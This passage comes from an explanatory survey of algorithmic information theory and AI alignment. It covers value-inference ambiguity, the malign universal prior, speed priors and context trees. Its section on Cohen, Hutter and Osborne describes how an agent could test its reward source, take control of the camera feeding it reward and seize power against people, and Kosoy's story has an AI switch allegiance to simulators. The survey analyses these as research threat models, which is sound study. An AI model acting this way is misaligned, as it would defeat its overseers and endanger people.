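The rational pair describes a competent player who wants money. The reversed pair, its double negation, describes a player who wants to lose money and always does the opposite of what would achieve that. Every pair (p, R) has a double negation (−p, −R) that gives the same policy, where −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative. In the rule-following pair, the planner contains the whole policy and the reward function is empty. Armstrong and Mindermann call such pairs degenerate.

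All three pairs predict the same play. But an assistant that took Alice's seat and maximised the inferred reward would win money for her under the rational pair and lose it under the reversed pair. Under the rule-following pair, it would have no reason to prefer either action.

The rule-following planner ignores its input, so it is compatible with any reward function. Alice's behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann add a bound by Tom Everitt and colleagues on the loss that can result from this ignorance. Whatever policy the assistant follows, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest loss possible for any policy under any reward function.

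### Why short descriptions do not decide

An Occam prior would solve the problem if the sensible pair had a much shorter description than the others. This cannot happen in an ordinary programming language, and the proof has three steps.

1. Start with the shortest program for any pair compatible with π, sensible or not.
2. Add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. The program now produces π.
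3. Add an instruction to build a planner that ignores its input and follows π, and attach a reward function that is zero everywhere.

The result is a degenerate pair, and its complexity exceeds that of the shortest compatible pair by at most c bits, the length of the added instructions. The same method gives a degenerate pair with all the complexity in the reward function. That function gives 1 for whatever action π takes and 0 for every other, and the planner simply picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Reversing both signs in a pair also takes only a short instruction, and doing it twice restores the original, so

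|K(−p, −R) − K(p, R)| ≤ c.

If c is 10 bits, an Occam prior can favour a reward function over its exact opposite by at most 1,024 to 1 between these two pairs, and it might favour the opposite.

As with the lamp rules, someone could design a language that favours any chosen pair. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit the result to what they call reasonable languages, in which the operations in the proof can be written briefly.

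The proof shows that degenerate pairs are close to the shortest, but Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible pair is longer. A sensible pair has to specify how strong each bias is. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods in one experiment, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures, and the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that picking out one sensible pair takes a lot of information beyond the policy.

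This part of the argument is weaker. If people's behaviour really comes from something like a planner and a reward function, a sensible pair can be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the policy. The shortest program for a degenerate pair would then contain the sensible pair and be slightly longer. The conjecture's reasoning also seems to imply that Occam's razor is useless in physics, which few people believe, since one could describe the history of the universe by physical laws and initial conditions, or by empty initial conditions and a "law" that lists every event. The comparison is imperfect, because a physicist who could predict the result of every possible experiment would have little left to find out, while an assistant that could predict Alice's every move would still not know whether to win her money or lose it. Even if the conjecture is false, the sensible pair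 is at most c bits shorter than its double negation.

Other measures of simplicity do not change the result much. A measure that also counts running time penalizes the pair with all its complexity in the reward function, because the planner has to run the whole policy again for each action it considers. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that a planner can avoid this repetition if it can read the reward function's source code, and the rule-following planner does not have the problem at all. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes the standard degenerate pairs, but not a pair that keeps the policy in the planner for half of all situations and in the reward function for the other half.

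### Assumptions that restore the inference

People routinely judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that people did not learn these assumptions from observation. Asking people what they want does not remove the need for such assumptions, because an answer is one more action, and using it as evidence requires assumptions about the person's honesty and self-knowledge.

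Information about how a person reaches decisions can help show what the person wants. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice does not know Bob's hand. She has two kings, and the table shows a king, a queen, two tens and a seven. Of the 990 pairs of cards Bob could hold, only the other two tens would beat her, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and be relying on his confidence. If her decision procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she wants money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls when it is below one half, she wants to charm him. This inference works only if the quantities in the procedure represent what they appear to represent, which is hard to establish for a brain.

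The example also shows that beliefs can be as ambiguous as rewards. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies this ambiguity, treating an agent's behaviour as only partial evidence of its model of the world. An observer may therefore be able to predict only a set of possible actions for the agent after its environment changes.

Shah and colleagues tested assumptions that might make the inference possible. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This is not enough, because a person who consistently minimises −R behaves like one who consistently maximises R. They therefore also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the method is given the person's true reward on some of the tasks. Either assumption rules out the minimiser with reward −R. In simulated navigation tasks, they trained a neural network to imitate the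 planners of agents with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence. Learning the planner sometimes gave better results than assuming the wrong bias. But a neural network plans less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the resulting loss was far larger than the gain from learning the bias.

A stronger assumption fixes the planner completely. In one common model, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a theorem on what remains ambiguous in that case. The reward r(s, a) for action a in state s predicts the same behaviour as

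r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β · E[Φ(s′)],

where Φ is any bounded function of the state, s′ is the next state and β is the discount factor. The added terms give the agent Φ at each state and take back its discounted value at the next. Over a whole history they cancel except for Φ at the starting state, which no action can change.

This leftover ambiguity is harmless while the environment stays the same. In a new environment, where actions lead to different states, the terms may no longer cancel. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that observations from sufficiently different environments let an inferred reward carry over to new ones, even if the observations do not fully identify it. More environments do not remove the ambiguity between planner and reward, because Armstrong and Mindermann's method already starts with the complete policy.

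A fixed planner can be the wrong one. Shah and colleagues point out that if a method explained the graduate student's behaviour by a strong preference for immediate rewards, it might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant could then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider some error in the planner unavoidable, since a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology. They derive conditions for how far behaviour can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward becomes wrong. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward and better models led to smaller ones.

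### Two hypotheses about the source of reward

An agent that receives rewards can be similarly uncertain about its own goal, because its data contain the reward signal but not the state of the world the signal is supposed to indicate. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne examined the consequences in a 2022 paper, *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*.

Cohen and Hutter explain the argument in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The hypothesis that reward equals the number on the box and the hypothesis that it equals the number the camera sees both fit every past reward. Unlike Alice's three pairs, these hypotheses make different predictions that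 the agent can test. If it puts a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera, its reward will match the paper. This refutes the box hypothesis, and the agent's best plan is then to control what the camera sees.

In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen calls the box hypothesis distal and the camera hypothesis proximal, and argues that description length favours the box only in some settings. For an agent that knows only chess, "reward comes from winning" is far shorter than a hypothesis that describes a planet with a computer that scores the game. An agent that does practical work in the world has to model cameras and computers anyway, so specifying the camera's number instead of the box's takes few extra bits.

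How many bits matter depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose the box hypothesis is 5 bits shorter, so the camera hypothesis has a probability of 1/33. The agent earns 0.7 per step by improving the world and could earn 1 by controlling the camera, if the camera hypothesis is true. A test that costs one unit of reward then gains 0.3/33 per later step on average, and is worthwhile if more than 110 steps remain. If the box hypothesis is 20 bits shorter, the test is worthwhile only with more than about 3.5 million steps to go. (The lengths and rewards are invented for easy arithmetic.)

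Cohen lists six assumptions behind the argument:

- The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and recognises the value of information.
- Its prior does not favour the box hypothesis overwhelmingly.
- Experiments are cheap.
- Some available course of action would give the agent enough power to secure its reward.
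- A sufficiently advanced agent beats a less capable opponent in a contest that it is possible to win.

The first four lead to tampering, and the last two lead to catastrophe. The agent can always use more energy to make it slightly more certain that the camera will keep recording a 1, for example by defending it against asteroids or people. Cohen and Hutter conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would leave no energy for human survival. Cohen doubts that the argument applies to weaker agents, because people would switch off an agent that tampered openly but could not resist them.

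Critics of the first assumption argue that training uses reward to select among policies, and that the selected policy need not represent reward or pursue it. For example, a dog from a line bred to do tricks may know nothing about the breeding programme. Cohen replies that an agent which meets new tasks has to discover what counts as success while it acts. A player of unfamiliar video games, for instance, has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and it can interfere with whatever it observes. This reply is persuasive for agents that must learn new goals, but it does not cover an agent trained for one narrow task.

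Human evolution looks like a counterexample, since natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet few people make that their aim. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and responds only to events that have happened. Sperm banks, for example, are too recent to have affected it, whereas a training algorithm with a good model of the world can test policies in situations that have never occurred.

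Designers might try to teach the agent the difference by covering the camera during training and pressing a button that means "ignore this reward". The camera hypothesis still fits the data if it is changed to say that reward equals what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. Each such exception makes the hypothesis slightly longer, and Cohen would like researchers to find out whether enough exceptions could make the agent disregard it.

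Agents that plan only a short way ahead, say an hour, avoid the problem more directly. An experiment uses up a large share of the time such an agent cares about, and the agent would struggle to seize much power within the hour. Cohen warns that the agent might still gain by breaking the clock that marks the end of the hour, so a safe limit depends on how long breaking the clock would take.

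## Thought experiments about simulators in the prior

The agent with the magic box had to work out which part of the world its reward came from, and a few bits of description length could decide the answer. The same question arises on a larger scale with observations. The hypotheses in the universal prior are programs that print the agent's observations, so a program that simulates a whole universe must also specify which small part of it the agent observes. In a 2016 post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that intelligent beings in other simulated universes could exploit this requirement to manipulate the forecasts of anyone who used the universal prior for important decisions.

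### The cost of locating an observer

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, divides a hypothesis into a program q that generates a universe and a program s that extracts one observer's data from it. Among the pairs that reproduce all the observations so far, Hutter selects the one with the smallest total,

Length(q) + Length(s).

Without the second term, some absurd theories would get the most weight. For example, a few lines of code can print the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on as one endless string. Every finite string appears somewhere in it, including a complete record of our universe, but stating where that record begins takes about as many bits as the record itself. Another short program runs all programs in turn and so generates every computable universe. Picking out ours requires specifying the program that generates it, so this theory saves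 no bits either.

Specifying an observer's location within a single universe can take few bits. Hutter guesses that a program for the known laws of physics would take about 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest might take a tenth of that, or 16,000 bits. If a program lists all the stars that have ever existed by date of creation, it takes about 75 bits to pick out the Sun, another 3 to pick out the Earth among eight planets, and 33 to pick out one person among seven billion. Hutter considers these 111 bits a tiny addition, worth making for the better predictions of theories with large universes.

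However, the 111 bits cover only the positions in the lists. The program s also has to define a star and a person in terms of the underlying physics, and turn the signals in one optic nerve or one camera into a string of bits. The argument about simulators depends on the length of that part of the program, which nobody knows.

### From simple universes to manipulated forecasts

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out Christiano's argument in detail. A prior is "malign" if agents with their own aims control a substantial part of its predictions. The argument has six steps.

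1. Some very short programs simulate universes with simple laws. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are alive.
2. Intelligent life may evolve in such a universe and spread through it. This may take a very long time, but the universal prior has no penalty for running time.
3. The inhabitants discover that their laws are simple. They infer that short programs simulate their universe and print data from some part of it, so what they do affects the universal prior.
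4. They work out which parts of their universe a short program would probably read. In the Game of Life, one candidate is a cell that was alive at the start, sampled at regular intervals.
5. They simulate other universes and look for someone who is about to base an important decision on the universal prior. They then write that person's observations into the cells they have chosen. Any program that reads those cells predicts the observations correctly and gains posterior weight.
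6. At the decisive moment they write something else, which pushes the forecast in the direction they want.

People could in principle do the same. Xu describes a program that simulates our universe and, starting in 2100, prints 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 otherwise. Anyone who could move iron to and from the Moon would control the program's output. The program would have a tiny weight in the prior because its description is so specific, but simulators would look for places with much shorter descriptions.

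The simulators' program can predict correctly and then deceive without extra bits to specify the change. The reversing lamp rule needed nine more bits than the steady rule because it had to state its exception. The simulators' program contains the laws of their universe, its starting conditions and a place to read from, and the inhabitants' plan to deceive follows from these, just as human history would follow from a program for our physics.

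Xu illustrates how the shortest program can take such a detour by imagining a version of Python in which programmers must type every letter and digit ten times, except inside quotation marks. For most tasks, the shortest program in this language is a single command, typed with the repetitions, that runs ordinary Python code written inside quotation marks. If ordinary Python lacks some security feature of the new language, most of the shortest programs lack it too. Similarly, the shortest program that predicts what a person will type next might simulate the person, the Earth, our whole universe, or a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours.

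### Comparing the description lengths

The direct hypothesis consists of our universe's laws, its starting conditions and a pointer to the agent's camera. Suppose these take n bits. The simulators also have to find our universe and our camera among all the possibilities. If they divided their effort among universes and places according to the universal weights, only about 2^−n of it would go to this camera. Their program would then have the same n-bit penalty as the direct hypothesis, plus the bits needed to describe their own universe and output channel, so the direct hypothesis would get more weight.

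The simulators can shorten their hypothesis by ignoring places where they have nothing to gain, such as the interior of a star or the camera of someone with no important decision to make. If the places they care about make up a fraction 2^−k of the total weight, ignoring the rest saves k bits. The simulators' hypothesis is shorter if this saving exceeds the number of bits needed to describe their universe and channel. The table gives two cases, with lengths invented for easy arithmetic.

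| Part of the description | Direct hypothesis | Simulators, k = 100 | Simulators, k = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulators' universe and output channel | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Our laws and starting conditions | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pointer to the camera | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Saving from ignoring other places | 0 | −100 | −300 |
| Total in bits | 1,400 | 1,500 | 1,300 |

The direct hypothesis outweighs the simulators' hypothesis by a factor of 2^100 if k is 100, but the simulators' hypothesis outweighs the direct one by the same factor if k is 300. The complexity of our physics doesn't affect the comparison, because it appears in every column. The comparison depends on how many of the bits that locate the camera can be saved by the simulators' own interest in important decisions.

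Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, calls the universe of the agent that uses the prior Predictoria and the simulators' universe Adversaria. The post quotes a comparison by the computer engineer Wei Dai, who assumes for simplicity that the two universes have the same laws P:

- direct hypothesis: K(P) + K(starting conditions of Predictoria | P) + K(pointer to the agent's planet);
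- simulation hypothesis: K(P) + K(starting conditions of Adversaria | P) + K(pointer to the simulation).

Dai supposes that Adversaria's inhabitants build a trillion physical copies of Predictoria, with hidden machines that can alter crucial events. If the two universes have equally complex starting conditions and each copy is as easy to point to as the original, each copy has about the same weight as the original, so the copies together outweigh it by about a trillion to one.

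That conclusion depends on the form of the pointer. If the shortest pointer gives coordinates in space and time, each copy has its own coordinates, and the copies' weights add up as Dai says. But if the shortest pointer describes the set of simulations and then gives a number to select one, that number takes about 40 bits. Each copy then has about a trillionth of the weight it would otherwise have, which cancels the advantage of having a trillion copies.

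Wyeth traces the simulators' possible advantage to the difficulty of describing an agent. A string of data could come from inside a star or from a random dust cloud, so the direct hypothesis needs extra bits to specify that the data come from sensors attached to a brain or a robot. The inhabitants of Adversaria would simulate only decision makers, so the simulation hypothesis can omit most of these bits. Wyeth doubts that this saves many more bits than it takes to describe Adversaria's physics. Intelligent life fills Adversaria, so a program that already contains Adversaria's laws could define intelligence in few additional bits. It could then use this definition to find the agent in Predictoria, without anyone in Adversaria controlling its output.

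### What informal estimates can establish

A working program sets an upper bound on a description length. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code have written the Game of Life in 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu adds a starting pattern and an instruction for reading a cell, and estimates a total of about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, for a universe with intelligent life. Nobody has shown that such a small starting pattern leads to intelligent life, and Xu gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The choice of language alone can change the weight by a factor of 2^720, which is the difference between 6 and 96 bytes.

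Estimates of the saving vary even more. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that strongly favours a given group of simulators, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Together, these figures imply a saving of 30 to 40 bits, too little to offset the description length of a 128-bit universe. Xu separately estimates that the data provide at least a million bytes of information by showing that someone is using the prior, on a particular machine, for an important decision. This larger figure also accounts for how rare observers and users of the prior are. A saving near that size would far exceed the description length of the simulators' universe.

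Christiano guessed that, among programs that do anything interesting, simulators might have a weight above one in a million or one in a billion, a penalty of only 20 to 30 bits. With that penalty and Xu's smaller estimate of the bits saved, the simulators would win narrowly. The result therefore depends on guesses that nobody can check.

Xu describes the argument as closer to an existence claim than to a claim about all simulators, because one suitable universe would be enough. But that universe has to be simple compared with every honest program that predicts the data equally well. Some honest program may locate the camera in a way that nobody has thought of, and no general method can rule this out, since Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Informal estimates can identify the quantities that matter and show that the argument is not obviously inconsistent, but they cannot establish that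 simulators control even 1% of the prior.

### Replies to the argument

The bounds on total error mean that simulators cannot have lasting influence over a pure predictor in a computable environment, because each false forecast lowers their program's posterior weight. However, the bounds do not limit when errors occur, and simulators would save their false forecasts for the decisions they care about most.

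The bounds also assume that the environment is computable, which may not hold if people act on the forecasts of an incomputable predictor. Suppose the predictor forecasts a run on a bank and the published forecast causes the run. The forecast was correct, so the program behind it loses no weight. Simulators can then keep their influence by choosing among self-fulfilling forecasts. Whether they can cause lasting harm therefore depends on both the prior and how people use the predictor.

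Dai suggests that simulators could keep their combined weight by stopping each altered simulation and using its resources for a new one that starts from the unaltered history. Wyeth replies that the hypothesis must also specify when the simulators will intervene. Only moments with short descriptions add little to the hypothesis's length, and these become rare as time passes. For example, fewer than 2^20 moments (about a million) have descriptions shorter than 20 bits, so they make up at most about 0.1% of a billion steps. The agent should eventually learn that it is not in this type of simulation. But complexity grows very slowly with time, so Wyeth accepts that the possibility could influence an agent for many years, particularly around important events.

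#### Finding the output channel

Simulators cannot see which part of their universe the program prints. Suppose a Turing machine has separate rules for running the universe and for writing output, with 80 output instructions that can each write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. There are 3^80 sets of output instructions, about 10^38, and nothing inside the universe reveals which set the machine uses. Even if the simulators build a huge beacon, the program may not read from it.

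Christiano answers that the direct hypothesis has the same difficulty, because almost no simple output rule happens to read the data from a particular camera. The simulators can also write to many places at once. If our physics were the Game of Life, the data on a hard disk would be a complicated moving pattern that only a long program could read. Simulators could instead encode their message in a single cell over successive steps. In Christiano's invented figures, a fraction 2^−1,000 of output rules read the camera and 2^−600 read the most energetic events in the universe. Simulators who controlled those events would have a 400-bit advantage in locating their output, and they would not need to know the actual output rule.

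Timing is another difficulty, because the simplest output rules start at the beginning of the universe, long before anyone is alive to control them. Xu notes that some enormous numbers have short descriptions, so a rule that starts later need not be much longer. However, Wyeth credits Abram Demski with the observation that pointers to very late times in Adversaria may be too complicated, in which case intelligent life would have to evolve fairly quickly.

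#### Simulating users of an incomputable prior

The universal prior is incomputable, so beings in a computable universe cannot run it or exactly simulate anyone who does. They can simulate people who use a computable approximation. But a practical approximation would probably favour programs that give answers quickly, and a program that runs a whole universe until its inhabitants simulate another is extremely slow. These beings could then influence the exact prior but would have little influence over practical approximations of it.

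Self-reference makes this worse. If the simulated predictor considers the simulators' own universe as a hypothesis, the simulation contains a copy of the simulators. Each level runs more slowly than the one above it, so the copy lags behind the original. By the time the simulators see which of their actions the predictor reads, they may have taken those actions long ago.

Defenders of the argument reply that simulators need only understand the predictor approximately. An expert adviser, for example, can influence a government by guessing how its officials choose whom to trust, without modeling the government in detail. The reply is reasonable, but anyone who relies on it must show that beings too limited to run a predictor can still understand it well enough to choose its errors. Nobody has yet shown this for the universal prior.

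#### Costs and competition

The simulators would have to use computing resources that they could use for other purposes. Xu replies that the amount needed is roughly fixed, so they could spread it over many universes and output channels. They would need more computation if the predictor's use of the prior depended on precise historical details, because their simulations would then have to be very accurate. Xu therefore suggests using such details to choose the machine that defines the prior, so that no simulators could work out which version to target without a lot of computation.

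Many groups of simulators with different aims might also cancel one another out, but Xu gives two reasons why they might not. Weights fall exponentially with description length, so a single group could dominate the prior on a given machine, and different groups may care about different decisions. If 100 groups did have equal influence over one decision, each could intervene with a probability of 1%. They might also bargain without communicating, by predicting what the others would accept, which philosophers call acausal trade. This adds further uncertain assumptions, because the groups must be able to identify one another and make those predictions.

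Xu also considers what happens if everyone distrusts the universal prior. If nobody uses it for important decisions, simulators have no reason to manipulate it. But this protection fails if some civilisation has enough computing power to start using a close approximation before anyone there recognises the danger.

### Hypotheses stated from the agent's viewpoint

Wyeth used to reject the argument for a more basic reason. If the universal prior is a sound way to form beliefs and it gives substantial weight to being in a simulation, then a sound reasoner should take that possibility seriously. The simulators' influence would then result from good reasoning, and it would be a mistake to call it an attack.

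Wyeth changed position in 2025, after conversations with other researchers, because the universal prior does not favour hypotheses in which the reasoner is a physical part of the universe it observes. The direct hypothesis therefore needs many bits to specify that the data come from a robot's sensors and not from a random dust cloud, even though an agent that knew it was a robot would not find this surprising. These extra bits can give an advantage to simulators who are interested only in decision makers.

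The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy had made a similar diagnosis in a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Kosoy calls an agent "cartesian" if its hypotheses refer directly to its own actions and observations. A scientific theory describes a world that contains many observers, so a cartesian agent needs extra rules to connect the theory to its own data. Malign hypotheses have an advantage because they need fewer bits for these rules.

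Kosoy illustrates the danger with a story. Seven wizards summon a highly intelligent being to save their world, and it wakes with a strong wish to help whoever summoned it. It soon understands the laws of that world, but it cannot explain why it is itself and not one of the wizards or a milkmaid in a nearby village. It works out which simple universes produce civilisations and what those civilisations tend to want. Many of them would simulate a world like this one and concentrate on the being's point of view. The simulation hypothesis does little to explain the world's laws, but it explains the being's position in that world very well. The being concludes that the simulators are its true summoners and sets out to serve them.

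In Kosoy's view, the danger requires only a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses stated from the agent's viewpoint, and enough intelligence to reason about other universes. It could therefore affect agents that do not use the exact universal prior, including those whose priors penalise long running times. Kosoy thinks a robust defence probably has to change how hypotheses refer to the agent. In the review, Kosoy describes this informally and leaves the formal analysis for later. That analysis would have to cover agents that cannot simulate any of their hypotheses exactly, and Solomonoff's theory does not cover such agents.

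In the discussion that followed, a commenter doubted that a sensible reasoner would ever be more than 95% confident in a conclusion about simulators, and suggested that an AI system could stop and ask for help whenever its motives conflicted. Kosoy replied that a system that stopped for every small conflict would stop constantly. If it tolerated small conflicts, malign hypotheses would still win, because they would seem astronomically more likely than the truth to a cartesian agent. Kosoy assumes here that the simulators' hypothesis is a very large number of bits shorter than the true one, but the size of that difference is disputed.

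Wyeth still has strong reservations and lists what the argument requires of Adversaria:

- Its laws and starting conditions must be simple.
- It must evolve intelligent life from those laws. If a program had to describe intelligence explicitly, it could use that description to point directly to the agent in Predictoria.
- The evolution must probably be fairly quick.
- The inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other possible universes.
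- They must have enough computing power for a large number of simulations.
- They may have to coordinate with other groups of simulators, although beings in computable universes may find it hard to reason about one another.

Predictoria must be computable and preferably simple, or Adversaria would need far more simulations to include it. Its inhabitants must also be able to reason about Adversaria, at least approximately, for the threat to influence them. Even if these conditions hold, Wyeth thinks Adversaria has no large advantage at the start and loses weight over time.

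Wyeth compares the argument to one for the existence of God. It would be surprising to be a conscious being rather than a rock, so perhaps a conscious creator made the universe and takes an interest in beings like itself. Wyeth had expected Occam's razor to reject this reasoning, but now thinks that Solomonoff induction would give it more weight than people should. Wyeth still guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

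### Boltzmann brains

Cosmologists face a related problem about locating observers. A Boltzmann brain is an observer that forms by chance in matter at thermal equilibrium, has a brief experience with false memories of an orderly past, and dissolves. In some models of the universe, Boltzmann brains vastly outnumber ordinary observers. If people who accept such a model consider themselves equally likely to be any observer with their experiences, they must conclude that they are almost certainly Boltzmann brains. Their evidence for physics would then be an illusion, so some physicists reject any model with this consequence.

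Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland argue in an appendix to *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that the Boltzmann brain problem is a form of the no-free-lunch theorem and does not depend on the cosmological model. An agent that gives equal weight to every sequence of observations expects any order it has seen to disappear at the next moment, even if the universe contains no Boltzmann brains.

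Knowing the laws of physics does not help an agent that considers every state of the universe equally likely. Its beliefs then match heat death, the final equilibrium, and stay the same as time passes. Even choosing the laws would not help, as long as entropy cannot decrease. To record the state e of its surroundings, a memory in state m would have to change the pair (m, e) into (e, e), which destroys the information in m. A reversible process can change (0, e) into (e, e), but this works only if the agent knows its memory is blank, which it cannot know if it considers every state equally likely.

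Suppose the agent does start with a gigabyte of memory in a known state. It can then make some measurements, but the entropy of its beliefs stays within a gigabyte of the entropy of heat death. That difference is less than 10^−13 joules per kelvin, far too little to support any conclusion about large-scale order.

A universal prior avoids this result because a program in which the order breaks down has to specify when, as the reversing lamp rule did. The agent therefore expects ordinary experience to continue, even if it knows that the universe contains far more Boltzmann brains than ordinary observers. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that the number of Boltzmann brains in a model is no reason to reject that model.

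The bits needed to specify a location also suggest why simulators might succeed where Boltzmann brains do not. Hutter compares Boltzmann's idea to an endless random string, which contains every finite pattern but is useless for prediction without a very long pointer. Chance does not make a Boltzmann brain easy to find, but simulators would deliberately put their data where a short program would read them. An agent that can dismiss Boltzmann brains may therefore still be vulnerable to simulators.

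Müller (2017), in *Law without law*, proposes algorithmic probability as the basic law for what an observer will see next. *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) develops this idea and denies that "Am I an ordinary brain or a Boltzmann brain?" has a literal meaning. On this view, a person is a state of information rather than any one of its physical copies, so the number of copies does not determine what the person will experience next.

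*Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) advises against claiming that this eliminates the Boltzmann brain problem for cosmology, since the result holds only within the theory. It also notes that a cosmological model alone does not imply that someone should expect to be a Boltzmann brain. That conclusion needs a further assumption about how likely a person is to be each observer. Researchers still disagree about whether algorithmic idealism gives a coherent replacement for that assumption.

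## Predictors and agents built on length-based weights

The universal prior does not penalize running time, which lets programs that simulate whole universes compete and makes the prior incomputable. An obvious way to get a predictor that can be run is therefore to penalize programs for the time they take.

### Speed priors

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first speed prior in 2002. It uses a search procedure called FAST, which works in phases. In phase i, FAST runs every program of up to i bits, and a program of length ℓ gets 2^(i−ℓ) steps, so each extra bit halves its time. The prior is

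S_Fast(x) = Σ over phases i of 2^−i · Σ 2^−length(p),

where the inner sum runs over the programs that print x in phase i. For example, a 5-bit program that needs 8 steps first gets them in phase 8, where it contributes 2^−8 · 2^−5, or 2^−13. It prints x again in every later phase and contributes half as much each time, so its total is 2^−12.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that a program of length ℓ that needs t steps contributes about 2^(−2ℓ)/t to Schmidhuber's prior. They also define a simpler variant:

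S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^−length(p) / t(p, x),

where t(p, x) is the number of steps that p takes to print x. In this variant, doubling the running time costs as much as one extra bit. In Schmidhuber's version an extra bit costs as much as quadrupling the time.

Under both priors, slow hypotheses lose weight even if they predict perfectly. Suppose a 20-bit program takes n² steps to print the first n observations, and a 40-bit program prints the same observations in n steps. Under S_Kt, the shorter program starts with about a million times the weight of the longer one, but the longer one overtakes it after about a million observations. Since their predictions are identical, this shift comes entirely from the penalty on running time.

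The penalty grows with the logarithm of running time, so evidence can still overcome it for a program that simulates a large universe. If a program updates 10^80 particles one at a time, each update of the whole universe takes 10^80 steps, which adds about 266 bits. The penalty can be far larger for quantum physics. The straightforward way to simulate N two-state quantum particles on an ordinary computer tracks 2^N numbers, which adds N bits, so 10^80 such particles would add 10^80 bits. No agent makes that many observations. Unless a much faster method exists, a program that lists everything observed so far would always outweigh the true laws, however well they predict. An agent with a speed prior would therefore lean towards hypotheses that compute only what it sees, like Yudkowsky's galaxies painted on a backdrop. Its forecasts might not suffer, but it could badly misjudge a decision whose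 consequences it will not observe.

The penalty on computation time does less to exclude simulators in other universes, because a history of 10^100 steps adds only 332 bits. The penalty would also count the steps used to simulate their worlds, but this helps only if those worlds take a lot of computation.

#### What the bounds guarantee

Filan and colleagues proved the first general loss bounds for speed priors. Their main theorem covers environments whose probabilities a program can estimate, up to a constant factor, in time polynomial in the length of the history. If a predictor that knows the true probabilities has expected loss L over n steps, a predictor using the speed prior S_Kt has expected loss at most 2D + 2√(LD) higher, where D grows like the logarithm of n.

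In a deterministic environment, L is zero. Suppose a 100-bit program computes the first n observations in n³ steps. The total log loss of S_Kt is then at most 100 + 3 log₂ n bits, or about 160 after a million observations and 190 after a billion. These figures are also upper bounds on the number of mistakes. The universal predictor's bound would stay at 100.

Schmidhuber's prior has a similar guarantee for deterministic sequences, but its performance on stochastic ones is an open question. A program that prints the results of coin tosses has to contain those results, and S_Fast reduces the program's weight by two bits (a factor of four) for each one. The same method of proof gives no useful guarantee here, because it allows about n bits of excess loss after n tosses.

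Filan and colleagues also studied how long the priors take to compute. The method is to run FAST phase by phase and stop once the missing contributions are small. After k phases, the missing part of S_Fast is at most 2^−k, so 20 phases, or about 40 million steps, bring it below one millionth. For S_Kt, their bound on the missing part is weaker, at 2/(k + 1), because very long programs may still finish quickly. Bringing this bound down to one millionth takes about two million phases, and the number of steps roughly doubles with each phase. Since the probability of a typical history shrinks exponentially with its length, the method needs time exponential in that length for S_Fast and doubly exponential for S_Kt.

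No polynomial-time algorithm can approximate either prior closely. If one did, its diagonal sequence, built as in Putnam's argument, would also be computable in polynomial time. The loss bound would then limit the predictor to logarithmically many mistakes on that sequence, which contradicts the fact that it gets every term wrong.

Vladimir Vovk showed in 1989 that a polynomial-time predictor is possible if its designer limits the hypotheses' information and running time in advance. Its guarantee holds only within those limits, whereas S_Kt covers every polynomial without requiring a choice of one.

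### Context trees

Another way to simplify the ideal is to keep weights based on code length but drop most of the hypotheses. Context-tree weighting, a compression method from the 1990s, uses only hypotheses in which the next bit depends on a limited number of recent bits. Each hypothesis is a binary tree. The most recent bit determines the first branch to follow, the bit before it determines the second, and so on down to a leaf, which holds the probability for the next bit.

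To encode a tree, one walks through it from the root, writing 1 at each branching point and 0 at each leaf. Leaves at the maximum depth need no symbol, because the tree can't branch there. A tree whose code is L symbols long has prior weight 2^(−L).

Suppose a lamp alternates between lit (1) and dark (0). The first two results, 1 and 0, serve as the starting context, and the next eight are 10101010. With a maximum depth of two, there are five possible trees.

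| What the tree looks at | Code | Weight before | Probability of the eight results | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1/2 | 1/936 | 1.4% |
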